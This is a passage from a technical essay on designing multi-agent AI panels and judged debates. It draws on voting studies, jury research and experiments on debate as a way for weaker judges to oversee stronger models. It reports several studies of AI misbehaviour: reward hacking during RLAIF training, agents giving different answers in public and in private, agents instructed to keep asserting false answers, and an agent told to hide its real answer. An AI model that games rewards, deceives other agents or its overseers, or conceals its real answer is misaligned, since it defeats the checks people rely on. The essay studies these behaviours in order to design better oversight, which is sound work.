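A correct minority is most vulnerable to this effect when the majority is one vote short of the threshold. If a seven-member panel needs six votes and is split 5–2, either dissenter can end the discussion by giving in. Davenport and Winet suggest hiding votes and making people more committed to the votes they have cast. A program can do both by keeping the blind votes in its log and not telling agents the tally or the threshold. Nobody has shown that agents respond to thresholds as these participants did, so the same panel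 is worth testing with and without that information.

### Decision rules in AI debates

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules in discussions among three agents. Each agent had a different expert role, but all three ran on the same model, which was Llama 3 8B in the main tests and Llama 3 70B in others. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

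In the consensus discussions, agents worked towards one shared answer and said whether they agreed with the previous message. Depending on the rule, the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. In the voting discussions, several answers could remain under consideration, and agents voted after three rounds. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them or approved as many as they liked.

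These are the average scores for the 8B model, leaving out approval voting:

| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Murder mysteries and similar puzzles (MuSR) | 54.8% | 28.4% |

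The reading scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus is better for knowledge tasks and voting is better for reasoning tasks. The table only partly supports this. Consensus was slightly ahead on all three knowledge tests, but voting's large advantage on reasoning came from two of the three tests, with almost no difference on the third.

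The discussions also differed in length, averaging 1.42 rounds under consensus and 3.38 under voting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of votes required. On the murder mysteries, consensus scored about the same as one agent working alone. The agents may have accepted an early answer without examining it properly.

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made little difference within the consensus group. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.2% on general knowledge and from 27.8% to 28.2% on the mysteries. A stricter rule changes little if the agents readily agree anyway. Stricter consensus rules did better, however, on reading questions whose answer wasn't in the text, perhaps because an agent that noticed the answer was missing had more chance to stop the others from making one up.

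Approval voting failed for a similar reason. Agents often approved every answer, so 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. A rule that makes agents choose between the answers avoids this problem.

Kaesberg and colleagues also had every agent draft an answer before reading the others, much like a blind round. This improved performance by up to 3.3%. Another method, limiting communication while agents refined their answers, improved it by up to 7.4%. On the multi-step questions, accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents and fall slightly with more discussion before the vote. The researchers didn't report how often correct minorities survived, so we can't tell from the results which rule protects them best.

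### Choosing a rule for an AI panel

The timing of the vote matters as much as the threshold. In Shu's code-review experiment, most panels were split in the blind round, but nearly all were unanimous after one round of debate. A unanimity rule would have stopped most panels from deciding on their blind votes, but it would have stopped very few after debate, even when they were wrong.

A high threshold is therefore most useful when a program applies it to the blind votes. If the votes fall short, the program can send the question for further work. The next table shows the results for seven agents in the two cases used earlier, where each agent is right 70% of the time on average.

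| Votes needed | Equally hard: wrong decision | Equally hard: no decision | Half easy, half hard: wrong decision | Half easy, half hard: no decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 7 | 13% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 of 7 | 3% | 32% | 16% | 27% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 67% | 5% | 45% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 92% | 0.8% | 64% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five removes many wrong decisions but leaves roughly three in ten questions undecided. Unanimity removes nearly all wrong decisions in these examples but leaves most questions undecided. The figures assume that the agents err independently on any given question. If all seven agents make the same mistake, the panel will decide wrongly at any threshold.

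A panel can use a different decision rule for each answer. In US criminal trials, the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict, but not every state requires unanimity to acquit (Povilonis 2026, *Nonunanimous Acquittals*). A code-review panel could accept a program only if every agent approves it, so a single agent that found a real bug could block it. But if seven agents each approved 95% of sound programs, and their errors were independent, the panel would reject about 30% of sound programs. These false rejections matter less when a rejection only leads to another check.

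A reasonable starting point for most panels is five or seven agents, using the accurate models whose errors are least correlated. The program can require four of five, or five of seven, blind votes to accept an answer without more work. After discussion, it can use a simple majority if every objection has an answer and the log still contains the blind votes. The designer should adjust the threshold according to how harmful errors and delays are.

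| Decision rule | What it does for a correct minority | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of blind votes | The minority always loses, but its answers remain in the log. | The panel always decides, including when most members share a mistake. |
| Simple majority after discussion | The minority can win by persuading others, but the majority can ignore it. | Discussion takes time and can turn right answers into wrong ones. |
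| Five of seven blind votes | Three dissenters can block a wrong answer, but one or two can't. | About three in ten questions need more work in the examples above. |
| Unanimous blind votes | Even one dissenter can block a wrong answer. | Most questions need more work in the examples above. |
| Unanimity after discussion | The majority has to win over every dissenter, by persuasion or by pressure. | Discussions take longer, more panels hang, and agents that conform may agree on a wrong answer. |
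| Unanimity for one answer only | A lone dissenter wins if the default answer is right. A minority defending the other answer can't win. | The panel wrongly chooses the default more often. |

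## Using the dissent that remains

Once a panel has voted, the program can accept the answer, reopen the discussion, run a test, refer the question to a person, or overturn the majority. The right choice depends on how likely the dissenters are to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Courts face part of this decision when a jury cannot agree on a verdict.

### Why juries hang

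*Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) found that an average of 6.2% of juries hung in 30 large urban jurisdictions. The researchers then studied felony trials in four cities, the same trials that Waters and Hans later used for *A Jury of One*. In these trials, 7.5% of juries hung on every charge and 12.8% hung on at least one. If an AI panel votes on several parts of a question, a designer who counts hung panels also has to decide whether a panel must deadlock on every part or on at least one to count as hung.

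Of the 43 hung juries whose final vote the researchers knew, 18 ended with only one or two jurors in the minority, but few juries hung after starting close to agreement. When at least 83% of jurors agreed on the first vote, 5 of 174 juries hung (3%), compared with 24 of 153 (16%) when the first vote was closer. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in Kalven and Zeisel's much smaller sample from the 1950s, where jurors who held out to the end had usually had allies on the first ballot.

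Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also identified the main reason the jury hung in 43 of 46 cases: weak evidence in 27, doubts about police testimony in seven, concerns about the fairness of the law in seven and the complexity of the case in two. Poor deliberation, such as personal conflict or domination by one or two jurors, contributed in 13 cases but was never the main reason. These were subjective judgements that no second researcher checked, but the jurors' own ratings also suggest that the evidence mattered. No jury hung in the cases that jurors rated clearest, while 24% hung on at least one charge in the most ambiguous ones. Jurors gave these ratings after the trial, so failing to agree may have made the evidence seem more ambiguous.

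A hung jury is therefore a sign of a difficult case, but it doesn't show that the dissenters were right. Judges gave their own view of 43 hung cases and would have convicted in 35 of them.

Asking a deadlocked jury to try again made no visible difference. Among juries that told the judge they were stuck, 8 of the 16 that got no help reached a verdict, compared with 10 of the 20 whose judge urged them to reconsider and 6 of the 13 that received further legal instructions. The numbers are small, and judges chose which juries to help. Arizona's rules also allowed judges to reopen a case for new evidence, the most direct remedy for weak evidence, but none did.

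Retrying a hung case before a new jury usually produced a verdict. In nine counties, 69% of these retrials ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 8% in another hung jury. Only a third of the hung cases reached a new jury, because most of the others ended in a plea deal or dismissal. A second AI panel may be less useful than a second jury, since new copies of the same models will tend to repeat the first panel's mistakes.

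### Dissenters who vote with the majority

Most of the dissenters in *A Jury of One* went along with the majority instead of hanging the jury. The study's estimate that 38% of juries had a dissenter is conservative. Waters and Hans found a dissenter on 54% of juries when they compared what jurors would have decided as a "one-person jury" with the jury's final vote instead of its overall result.

Those figures depend on how jurors understood the question. Some may have given the opinion they held before deliberating, or the verdict they would have preferred if they could have ignored the judge's instructions. About 12% didn't answer.

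Many of the dissenters who went along seem to have been unsure. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their certainty on the first vote at 5.3, compared with 5.6 for holdouts and 5.7 for the majority. More than 40% changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of other jurors. Dissenters held out 35% of the time when they favored acquittal but only 12.5% of the time when they favored conviction, so a final vote can hide one side's doubts more than the other's.

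### A private exit poll

An AI panel can ask every agent a clearer version of the one-person jury question after each decision:

1. The program stores the panel's decision, so that the poll can't change it automatically.
2. It gives each agent the question, the evidence and the discussion in a separate call, without the final tally. It tells the agent that no other agent will see the reply.
3. It asks what the agent would decide alone, taking into account everything it has read. The agent also gives its main reason and an estimate of how likely it is to be right.
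4. The program compares this reply with the agent's blind answer and its final vote.

An agent might first call a program faulty but then vote that it is sound. If it still calls the program faulty in a private poll, it probably went along with the others without being persuaded. If it calls the program sound, the designer can't tell from the poll whether a good argument or conformity changed its answer. Some differences between votes and private answers will also be random, so the designer should repeat the poll on a sample of questions to see how often agents contradict themselves.

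An exit poll is likely to be more useful for some models than for others. It would probably miss much of the lost dissent in models that reason before answering, since Mansuri and colleagues found that these models' private answers readily moved to the majority. It would probably reveal more in models that readily agree with their counterpart in public, since *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) found the largest gaps between public and private answers in the models that did so most.

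Private answers can also be worse than public ones. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran ten-agent discussions in which some agents kept asserting a false answer, using six models that included Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With three such agents present, the others gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Part of this gap arose because agents could hedge or ignore the claim in the chat, which a formal vote wouldn't allow. Still, the program should treat a difference between the public and private votes as a reason to check the answer, rather than simply replace the public vote with the private one.

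Reading a model's internal activity can't yet replace asking the model for its answer. Ni and Zou instructed an agent to report a different letter from its own multiple-choice answer, then tried to detect the original. Their first method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases, so they looked for traces of an unstated premise instead.

### A classifier that overturns majorities

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small program could tell from the record of a debate when the minority was right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, including science, school mathematics and commonsense reasoning. One agent played a rigorous auditor who resists conformity, another a balanced analyst and the third an intuitive challenger. After a blind round, they debated for two rounds, and in each they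 said whether they had changed their answer and why. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The final vote split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. Always choosing the correct side of a split would have raised this to 84.3%.

He and colleagues described each split debate with 22 features:

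| Type of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| How the agents argued | 10 | Whether the dissenter kept its answer throughout; how often each side added new arguments; how many endorsements each side's reasoning received |
| How the votes changed | 4 | The number of different answers in the blind round; the number of agents that changed their answer |
| GPT-4o's rating of the reasoning | 8 | Whether the dissenter found an error in the majority's logic; a score from 1 to 5 for each side; how many agents switched without a substantive reason |

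GPT-4o rated the reasoning without knowing the correct answer. The classifier, LightGBM, then combined the features using a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the split debates and used it to estimate the probability that the minority was right in each of the others. They repeated this until every split debate had an estimate. If a debate's estimate was above a chosen threshold, the program overturned the majority.

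They compared this with always following the dissenter and with having GPT-4o read the debate and decide:

| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always follow the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Classifier, all 22 features | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
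| Classifier, only the 10 features on how agents argued | 31 | 9 | 77.5% | +1.25 points |

GPT-4o could sometimes recognize correct minorities, since 42.7% of its reversals were right, compared with 25.5% of all dissenters. It still lowered accuracy because most of its reversals were wrong. He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. GPT-4o may also have done worse because it had to rule on every split, while the classifier could leave the majority alone unless its estimate was high. A stronger model, or an arbiter that intervened only when it was very confident, might have done better.

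The classifier's precision of 81.2% is probably an overestimate. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, from 0.60 for school mathematics to 0.94 for a test of what pronouns refer to. They picked the threshold that gave the largest net gain without overturning more than 5% of correct majorities, but they measured that gain on the same predictions they used to choose the threshold. A threshold chosen this way can look good because it happens to separate a few right reversals from wrong ones. They also allowed thresholds so high that the classifier would overturn almost nothing, so a loss on any benchmark was unlikely.

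Some of the results also depend on very few cases. The pronoun benchmark had a single reversal, and the science benchmark had five among 33 splits. When the researchers used one threshold for all six benchmarks, the overall gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points. They chose that threshold from the same predictions too, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting, or fitting a rule to the quirks of one dataset. Repeating the analysis with 20 random seeds always produced a gain, but every run used the same debates. A fairer test would set the threshold on one group of questions and measure the gain on another.

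The method seems most promising where the record contains a visible mistake. On school mathematics, all 11 reversals were right. He et al. suggest that these cases were easy to recognize because of the dissenters' new calculations and corrections. On a benchmark covering many science, technology and mathematics subjects, 16 reversals were right and 7 were wrong.

### When overturning or checking is worthwhile

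When exactly one side of a split is right, each right reversal gains an answer and each wrong one loses an answer. If a program makes *R* reversals and a share *p* are right, the net gain is

$$R(2p-1)$$

This is positive only when more than half the reversals are right. The classifier's 48 reversals gained 30 answers, while GPT-4o's 164 lost 24.

The break-even point changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a wrong majority answer and *O* the cost of overturning a right one. Overturning has the lower expected cost when

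$$p > \frac{O}{K+O}$$

Suppose a code-review panel approves a program 2–1, and releasing a faulty program is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The protocol should overturn the approval if the dissenter has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the panel instead rejects the program 2–1, the protocol should overturn the rejection only if the dissenter has more than a 90% chance of being right.

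A check costs money and may still leave the panel with the wrong answer. If a check costs *c*, any wrong answer costs *E*, and the decision after the check is right with probability *s*, checking is better than keeping the majority's answer when

$$pE > c + (1-s)E$$

For example, if a wrong answer costs $100, a check costs $5, and the decision after a check is right 95% of the time, the expected cost of checking is $10, including $5 for the remaining risk of error. The cheapest policy is to accept the majority's answer if the minority has less than a 10% chance of being right, overturn it if the chance is above 90%, and check otherwise.

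At these prices, checking would be better than automatic reversal even where the classifier intervened. About 19% of its reversals were wrong, and those errors would cost an average of $19 per reversal, compared with $10 for a check. The classifier may therefore be more useful for deciding which questions to check first.

The check's accuracy on difficult questions matters more than its overall accuracy. If decisions after a check are right only 75% of the time on split questions, checking costs $30 on average. Keeping the majority's answer costs $25.50 if the minority is right as often as in He and colleagues' experiment, so the check would waste money.

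### What should trigger a check

A designer can compare triggers by the share of the panel's errors they flag and the number of checks needed for each error found. In Shu's experiment, checking the 98 programs with 4–3 blind splits would have found 34 errors, about a third of the total, or roughly one error for every three checks. In He and colleagues' experiment, checking every final 2–1 split would have taken 686 checks and found 175 errors, 39% of the total, or roughly one for every four checks. The experiments used different panels and questions, so these figures don't show which trigger is better.

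| Trigger | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split in the blind round | Disagreement that existed before discussion | It also flags many correct majorities. |
| Split in the final vote | Dissent that survived discussion | It finds almost nothing if the panel readily agrees. |
| Private exit poll | Dissent that agents didn't express in their votes | It misses agents that privately adopted the majority's wrong answer. |
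| Unreadable answer | Questions an agent couldn't settle | It also flags simple formatting errors. |

How useful a final split is depends heavily on the panel. Shu's panels lost almost all their disagreement in one round, while the agents in He and colleagues' study were still split on 39% of questions after two. Those agents had different roles, including one that encouraged resistance to conformity, which may have helped preserve disagreement.

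Unreadable answers need their own category because trying again often doesn't fix them. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, 15.9% of answers to questions on accounting and auditing law were unreadable. Doubling the maximum reply length reduced this only to 14.0%, because 130 answers became readable but another 103 became unreadable. Most replies that reached the limit went back and forth between interpretations of the law without choosing one. A program should retry once to rule out a formatting error, then count the agent as undecided if its answer is still unreadable.

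For most panels, a split in the blind votes is a sensible first trigger, with the closest splits at the front of the queue. A question can move up if an agent's private answer in the exit poll contradicts its final vote. The exit poll requires another call to every agent, so it's worth running on every question only if tests show that it finds errors the blind votes miss.

### Minority reports and persistent dissenters

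A dissenting agent can write a minority report for whoever acts on the decision. The report should give the agent's answer, the best evidence for it and a check that could settle the matter. A report about code might include an input that crashes it, which someone could test in seconds. If an agent has since dropped its dissent, the program running the deliberation can attach the agent's original reasons from the blind round. The jury in a retrial starts over, but a second AI panel could receive the unresolved objections without learning how the first panel voted.

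None of these experiments tested minority reports, and a well-written report can make a wrong answer more convincing. He and colleagues judged that six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals happened because a mistaken dissenter behaved much like a correct one, for example by holding its position or offering apparently independent arguments. GPT-4o-mini was the dissenter in six of the nine reversals. It had been instructed to resist conformity as part of its role, so its persistence may have been a weaker sign that it had good evidence.

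An agent that often dissents wrongly can also use up the available checks. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 questions and only 100 answers can be checked. One agent dissents on 200 questions and is right on 10 of them. Other agents dissent on 60 different questions and are right on 18. Checking 100 of the 260 disputed questions at random would find about 11 errors. Checking the other agents' 60 questions first, then 40 of the first agent's, would find about 20.

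The problem can arise without any discussion. *OpenTWBench* once required three AI judges to approve each test question unanimously. Two judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions, while the third approved only 36% and so made most of the decisions. If every rejection had triggered a human check, people would have had to review at least 64% of the questions. *OpenTWBench* later tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate defects. All the competent judges caught every defect, and they disagreed only on subjective matters such as whether a question was interesting. A designer can use the same kind of test to learn whether a frequent dissenter notices real errors or applies a different standard.

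Reopening the debate may give a persistent dissenter more chances to mislead the others. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, when one agent kept asserting a false answer, 44.8% of the others gave that answer privately at the end, compared with 0.6% when no such agent was present. That agent had instructions to promote the false answer, so an honest but mistaken dissenter may do less harm. An outside check is still safer than more discussion, because it can settle the objection without giving the dissenter more rounds to repeat it.

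The program should record how often each agent's dissents prove right on each type of question, and use that record to decide which dissents to check first. It shouldn't ignore an agent with a poor record, because that agent may still be the only one to notice a serious error. Setting aside some checks for a random sample of that agent's objections would also show whether its accuracy has improved after a change of model or prompt.

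## Applying the findings when a judge decides between AI debaters

In a judged debate, the debaters argue and a separate judge decides. The judge is often a less capable model or a person without specialist knowledge. Each answer gets one debater, no matter how many agents would have favored it in a blind round, so a wrong answer can't have more debaters than the correct one.

If several judges decide together, a minority who see which debater is right may be outvoted or give in to the others. The debate may also leave out the right answer. If a program picks two of four possible answers at random and assigns a debater to each, it leaves out the right one half the time, and the judge can then only choose between two wrong answers.

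One way to avoid that forced choice is to have one agent propose an answer and another criticize it. The judge can then reject the proposal without knowing the right answer. If the debaters have assigned answers, the protocol could let the judge choose neither. A blind round before the program assigns sides would also reveal answers that only one agent gave, so the program could assign a debater to each of them, though none of the experiments below tests this.

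### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Developers could use a weaker judge's verdicts to supervise and train a stronger model, but only if the verdicts usually favor the truth. Irving and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

There are reasons to doubt that the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage. Some false arguments are persuasive but very hard for a judge to evaluate. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different debate format to address this problem. Also, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue better for positions they already hold, so a debater that believes the false answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. If both debaters are copies of a model that holds the mistaken belief, the one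 assigned the right answer may even be at a disadvantage.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see. Debate helped the judges more than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges. Much of debate's benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden story, which gave the judges new evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate helped little when judges could see everything the debaters saw, and could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

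### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. The weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied.

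They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself:

| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
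| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's view instead of checking it. The three pairings that benefited also involved the most capable models, so five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's advantage matters in itself. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. All these models are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

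Nearly all of debate's effect came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For the larger Qwen pairing on the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant that defended its own solution didn't match the benefit of debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a judge's verdicts to train the debaters. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver, who wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

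On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. It reached 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The critic's longer-term effect was probably more important. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness as training continued, and the solver's accuracy fell from its peak. Both held up much longer with a critic. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because critics with no limit soon won almost every debate. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

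Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver answer the critic helped only when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. A sensible starting point is therefore one answer and one critique, with a rebuttal added if tests show the judge needs it. Before using either version, a designer should use questions with known answers to check that the critic finds errors the judge misses and that the judge verifies the critic's claims.

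### What happens to minority judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied panels of judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words, writing simultaneously. The 507 human judges answered before and after the intervention. In every condition, about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic.

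| How people judged | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after conferring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Group discussion after a debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Debate helped people, but conferring afterward didn't help them further. The voting figures measure group decisions and the discussion figures measure individual answers, so the table doesn't show how much better voting is than discussion.

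Weighting votes by confidence lets a minority win without persuading anyone. If two judges choose one answer with confidence scores of 40 and 45, a third who chooses the other with a score of 90 outweighs them. Weighted voting had the highest accuracy after the debate, but it also started with higher accuracy, and both kinds of vote gained 19.4 points from the debate. The weights may therefore have added little to the debate's effect. Confidence was somewhat informative, since 75% of individual answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61.3% of all answers.

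AI judges benefited less reliably. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Majorities were as small as possible, 2–1 or 4–3, and favored each belief equally often. A simple vote would therefore be right about half the time if every judge kept its assigned belief, which makes the panels' overall accuracy less informative than what happened to their minorities. After reading the debate, the judges conferred for three rounds and could end in disagreement:

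| Judging panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On panels of identical judges, correct minority judges gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones, even though they were more confident in the three-judge panels. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge version from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results fit the idea that identical judges repeat one another's mistakes while mixed judges notice different flaws. However, the mixed judges also had different demographic personas, and the contrast between identical and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven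 judges. The judges told to believe a falsehood may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

Requiring a consensus made things worse. In panels of three Claude judges, the share of judges in the minority who switched rose from 25.1% to 53.8%. In panels where most judges had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% after the debate to 81.9% after conferring.

### Conferring before both sides have finished

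Judges could also confer during the debate, after one side has made its case. In Kerr and Jung's mock juries, mid-trial discussion helped the side whose strongest evidence was still to come, so conferring early in a debate could favor the side that makes its best point later.

This bias is easy to miss. Earlier studies of real trials had found no overall effect from early discussion, but Kerr and Jung explain in the extracts published by Palo Alto University that the effect could cancel out across trials if the strongest evidence sometimes comes early and sometimes late. A designer who checks only whether each side wins equally often could miss it for the same reason. A better test would compare debates with and without early conferring, separately for those in which the stronger argument came first and those in which it came last. The mock juries had one short discussion of evenly balanced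 cases, so the size of the effect could be quite different in an AI debate.

Another risk, seen in recordings of real juries, is that jurors allowed to discuss the evidence during a trial may also start discussing the verdict. Arizona had begun to let civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks if they reserved judgment on the outcome. In *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003) studied the 50 recorded juries. The court allowed 37 of them to talk during the trial and forbade the other 13 to do so. Of the 35 permitted juries that had a chance to talk, 22 included at least one juror who stated or invited a view on the verdict before deliberation. The researchers counted 201 such statements on these juries and none on the others, excluding one whose bailiff had mistakenly told the jurors to start deliberating.

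Jurors who stated an early view may still have had open minds, and talking may only have revealed opinions they would have formed anyway. But the court had told these jurors to reserve judgment, and most of the juries broke that rule at least once. A program that controls an AI panel's messages can prevent members from sharing early views instead of relying on an instruction.

Early discussion also helped jurors get the facts right. In five fairly complex trials that the researchers studied closely, jurors who disagreed about the facts nearly always arrived at an accurate account. In one, they worked out that a letter had come by fax but the signed contract had come back on Monday. Yet 64% of the exchanges in these five trials involved inferences from undisputed facts, so it would be hard to limit AI judges to discussing facts. An AI panel can get most of the benefit without discussion, because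 a judge that is unsure what a debater claimed can search the transcript, and the program can return the exact passage.

### Arguments about the debaters instead of the evidence

When judges confer, they can discuss either what the debaters argued or how trustworthy the debaters seem. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, studied this choice with mock juries that heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. They counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the stronger research. Individual jurors were more accurate when cross-examination exposed flaws in the weak research. The researchers call such information central, and information about an expert's credentials or pay peripheral.

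When jurors discussed the case in groups, however, groups were more likely to reach the accurate verdict if the jurors who favored the stronger expert made more peripheral comments. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these comments are easy to understand and can persuade jurors who don't follow the science. But they didn't assign jurors to make such comments, so something else about those groups may explain their accuracy.

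Peripheral comments helped when they came from jurors who already favored the right side, but in a real debate the right side isn't known in advance. A remark such as "this debater sounds more expert" could help a mistaken judge persuade others just as much. Requiring reasons based on the evidence is therefore safer, even though it may deprive a correct minority of a useful way to persuade.

### Rules for a judging panel

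Speaking order may also affect the judge's decision. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* had reported a bias towards the second speaker. If debaters have to take turns, a designer should run each question in both orders. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the study can't separate any effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

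Balancing removes a systematic advantage but doesn't make judges more perceptive. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when the debater with the right answer comes second and 40% of the time when that debater comes first. Two judges read the same debate in opposite orders and err independently. They would disagree 54% of the time. When they agreed, they would be right only 61% of the time:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

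A verdict that survives a change of order may still be wrong, so the panel needs other safeguards as well. These steps put the findings together:

1. The debaters write each round simultaneously. Half the judges see one side first in every round, and half see the other side first. No judge contacts another until both sides have finished.
2. Each judge then records a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons in a log, without seeing the other judges' scores. The options include "neither" if the right answer may be missing.
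3. Every reason quotes the passage or evidence it relies on. The program confirms that the quotation is real, and the judge explains how it checked the claim.
4. The program counts these blind verdicts. A panel of identical judges stops here, and sends close splits for an outside check. A mixed panel may confer if tests show that this corrects more verdicts than it spoils, but it doesn't have to reach a consensus.

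Quoting a passage shows only that a debater wrote it, so the judge also has to check the claim. If a critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge should trace the code or run it with an empty list.

Designers may also want to know what the judge would have decided without the debate. Asking the same judge beforehand could bias the final decision, because people who form a tentative verdict tend to distort later evidence in its favor. With AI judges, designers can ask a separate copy instead, so the judge that reads the debate hasn't already committed to an answer.

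### When judges stop changing their minds

If judges confer, they need a rule for when to stop. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model discuss tasks such as comparing two answers or spotting a false claim. Discussion could last up to ten rounds, but the researchers also tested a rule that stopped it once the results had settled.

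After each round, the rule counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question and estimates how judge accuracy is distributed across the whole set. It then compares this distribution with the one from the previous round:

$$D_t=\sup_{\psi}\left|F^t(\psi)-F^{t-1}(\psi)\right|$$

Here $F^t(\psi)$ is the estimated share of questions on which the judges' accuracy is $\psi$ or lower after round *t*, and $D_t$ is the largest gap between the two curves. Discussion stops when the gap is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. It usually stopped after four to seven rounds, with accuracy at most about one percentage point lower than after all ten.

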